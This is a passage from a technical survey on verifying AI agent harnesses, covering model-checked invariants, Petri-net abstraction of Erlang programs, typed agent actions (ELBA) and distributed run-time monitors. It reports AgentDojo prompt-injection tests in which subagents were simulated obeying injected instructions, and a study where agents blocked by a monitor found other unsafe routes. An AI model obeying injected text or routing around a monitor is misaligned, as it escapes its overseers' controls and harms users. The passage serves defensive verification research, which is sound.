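In this version, the language model proposes the clauses and model checkers decide which to admit, so a wrong proposal wastes time but can't make the proof unsound. With Claude Opus 4.6, the method found invariants for all 29 protocols tested. When the same model had to propose a complete invariant at once, with each failure reported back to it, it solved 23. On one transaction-commit protocol, it ran out of time after 44 attempts, while the combined method needed two model calls and 171 seconds. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash solved 27 with the combined method, so dividing the task seems to have mattered more than the model's strength. The search uses small instances, so Cao and colleagues then proved every invariant for instances of any size. Agents wrote most of those proofs.

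Even with the right invariant, a theorem prover may need hints to confirm that each step preserves it. Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos (2026), in *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration*, split a failing proof into cases and search each case for common patterns of hints. Their tool found the last missing hint in 86 of 103 tasks, taking between one minute and two hours.

Agents can write far larger proofs when the statements to be proved are already written. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, an expert-level library for verifying software, without human help. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a benchmark about Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per theorem.

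Agents succeed less often when they have to write both the program and the proofs. The best system in *Vero* (2026) fully solved 27 of 43 such repositories. The benchmark largely leaves out concurrent protocols, which most resemble agent systems. Two later works cover them. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can write complete proofs about real specifications, such as that of the Raft implementation in etcd, a distributed database. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), an agent writes a formal specification of a new protocol, devises invariants and proves a safety property that experts defined beforehand.

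The statement being proved may still not mean what was intended. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A person should therefore read the specification of the harness and the property, even if nobody reads the proof.

### Turning programs into Petri nets automatically

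A tool can build an over-approximation from the code, so the user need not supply an invariant. D'Osualdo, Kochems and Ong do this for the programming language Erlang in *Automatic Verification of Erlang-Style Concurrency* (2013). An Erlang program resembles an agent harness because its processes can start others without limit and each has an unbounded mailbox. A process takes the first message that fits one of the patterns it is waiting for and leaves the others in place.

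The tool Soter first analyses which points in the program each process can reach. The analysis ignores the call stack and cuts data off at a chosen depth. Processes that start at the same point in the code form a class. The Petri net has one place for each combination of class and program point, and one for each combination of class and message type. The message places count the messages waiting for any member of the class, so the net doesn't record their order or which member each one is for.

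D'Osualdo and colleagues prove that the net can simulate every step of the program, so the program is safe if no run of the net covers a bad marking. In one example, any number of clients update a shared value under a lock. The net doesn't distinguish the clients' requests, but the server grants one at a time and waits for the lock's release before granting the next. Two clients can therefore never update the value at once, which Soter proves in about 1.5 seconds.

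The tests of Soter covered 13 programs of 49 to 555 lines, and no check took longer than 6.5 seconds. Soter proved seven programs safe at its first setting and found a real error in another. For three more, it was inconclusive at first but succeeded after keeping more detail about data. For a firewall program, the extra detail increased the net from 35 to 74 places and the time from 0.44 to 2.69 seconds.

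The last two programs are safe, but Soter can't prove it at any setting. In one, a sender alternates bad and good messages, and the recipient discards every other message, so it uses only good ones. The net doesn't keep the order of messages, so it lets the bad ones through. In the other, a process starts one worker per task and collects the answers one by one. The call stack records which answers are still missing, but the net leaves it out and so lets the process return too early. Soter would raise the same false alarm on a harness that tracks its outstanding subagents this way.

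If the tool dropped the version numbers, it would also raise a false alarm on the versioned approvals, because they would all look alike. The verifier can mark one arbitrary version, as with the drafts in earlier sections. It can then prove the property with a Petri net, because only a review of the marked version can lead to that version's approval.

### Rules that the agents' language enforces

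In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) propose that agents act by writing short programs in a typed language. Their implementation, ELBA, uses Haskell and runs a program only if the type checker accepts it. In Haskell, a type describes what a computation returns and which effects it may have. A program of type Int can only compute a whole number, so the type checker rejects a program of this type that also deletes files.

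For the publishing example, a designer could offer agents these two operations:

```
review  :: Draft -> PubIO (Maybe Approved)
publish :: Approved -> PubIO ()
```

PubIO is the type of computations that use only the harness's operations. The library hides how to build an Approved value, so an agent can get one only from a successful review. A program that publishes an unreviewed draft therefore fails type checking. An agent could still edit an approved draft and then publish the older, approved text. Preventing this requires comparing versions at run time.

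Zhou and colleagues use the same construction to ensure that every entry in a bibliography comes from the database DBLP. In 100 tasks, none of the 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

A program may also start subagents. In the formal version, an agent call has the type

> agentₜⁿ : Defs → Prompt → Option *t*

where Defs lists the operations the subagent may use, *t* is the type its program must have, and *n* limits how deeply it can start further subagents. "Option" means that the call may return nothing. It does so at depth 0 or if the program fails the type check. Zhou and colleagues treat the language model as an arbitrary function that writes programs, which fits the assumption of an arbitrary model.

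The theorem concerns traces, the sequences of tool calls with visible effects. Any property of traces that the type system guarantees for all well-typed programs without agents also holds for all well-typed programs with agents. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function. At depth 0 the function returns nothing. At depth *n* + 1 it gets a program from the language model, replaces the agent calls in it with the functions for smaller depths, checks its type and runs it. By induction on *n*, the replacement leaves the traces unchanged. The whole tree of subagents therefore behaves like one ordinary well-typed program, whatever the depth limit.

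The theorem only extends a guarantee to subagents. Someone still has to show that the library's types express the intended rule, and all the surrounding code has to use the same language.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on tasks in the chat service Slack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. All the models resisted the benchmark's own attacks even without enforced rules. The researchers then simulated the worst case, in which a subagent that reads an injected instruction simply obeys it. Each figure below is out of 735 runs:

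| Model | Attacks resisted, with rules | Attacks resisted, without | Tasks completed, with rules | Tasks completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The rules stopped every attack but reduced the share of completed tasks by 23 to 33 percentage points. ELBA still completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, an earlier system that fixes its program before reading untrusted data, but took about three times as long.

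*Lean4Agent* also uses types and proofs, but it uses them to show that a workflow's graph is well formed and that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps should have established. For example, it can find a test step that needs the details of a fix when no earlier step passes them on. Unlike the theorem behind ELBA, this proof assumes that the model does each step properly.

A language model writes the pre- and postconditions. A manual check of 1,460 of them found errors in 36, none of which changed a verdict. Workflows that passed solved an average of 58 percent of 50 hard programming tasks, compared with 43 percent for those that failed. Each average covers only three workflows, but repairing the defect in one failing workflow raised its score from 52 to 62 percent. A designer can use both methods, since Lean4Agent helps a workflow succeed and typed actions limit the damage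 when a model misbehaves.

### Checking the run so far

A run-time monitor, as described in the first section, checks only the run so far, so it works even when no algorithm can decide whether a violation is reachable.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a single run and can only stop it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can enforce "never publish before a review" but not "eventually publish", because no finite run violates "eventually publish". It also can't exactly enforce a rule that compares runs, such as "the public post would have been the same if the customer data had been different". It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as no posting at all after an agent has read customer data. Such rules also block harmless posts, which is one reason ELBA completes fewer tasks with its rules on.

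When agents exchange messages, each agent may have only part of the run to check. Bollig addresses this with Causal Past Logic, whose conditions refer only to events that the deciding agent could have heard about, directly or through others. In his example, a committer may merge a patch only if the latest state it can see of the test agent concerns the same version of the patch, and it can see no test failure or restart since the tests last passed.

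Each agent keeps a table with a row for every other agent. The row records how many of that agent's events it has heard about and, for the latest one, the values needed to evaluate the conditions. Every message carries a copy of the sender's table. The recipient copies only the rows with a higher count than its own, so a late message can't overwrite newer information. Bollig proves that the value each agent computes for a condition is exactly the condition's value on the events visible to that agent, and Lean has checked the proof.

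For the merge condition with four agents, the monitor takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

The guarantee covers only visible events. If the tests have failed but the message reporting the failure has not arrived, the committer may merge. The versioned approvals have the same limit if the publisher learns the current version from messages instead of reading it directly. The harness then guarantees only that the published version has passed review and is the latest one the publisher knows of.

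Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that agents complete their tasks safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents that use tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty.
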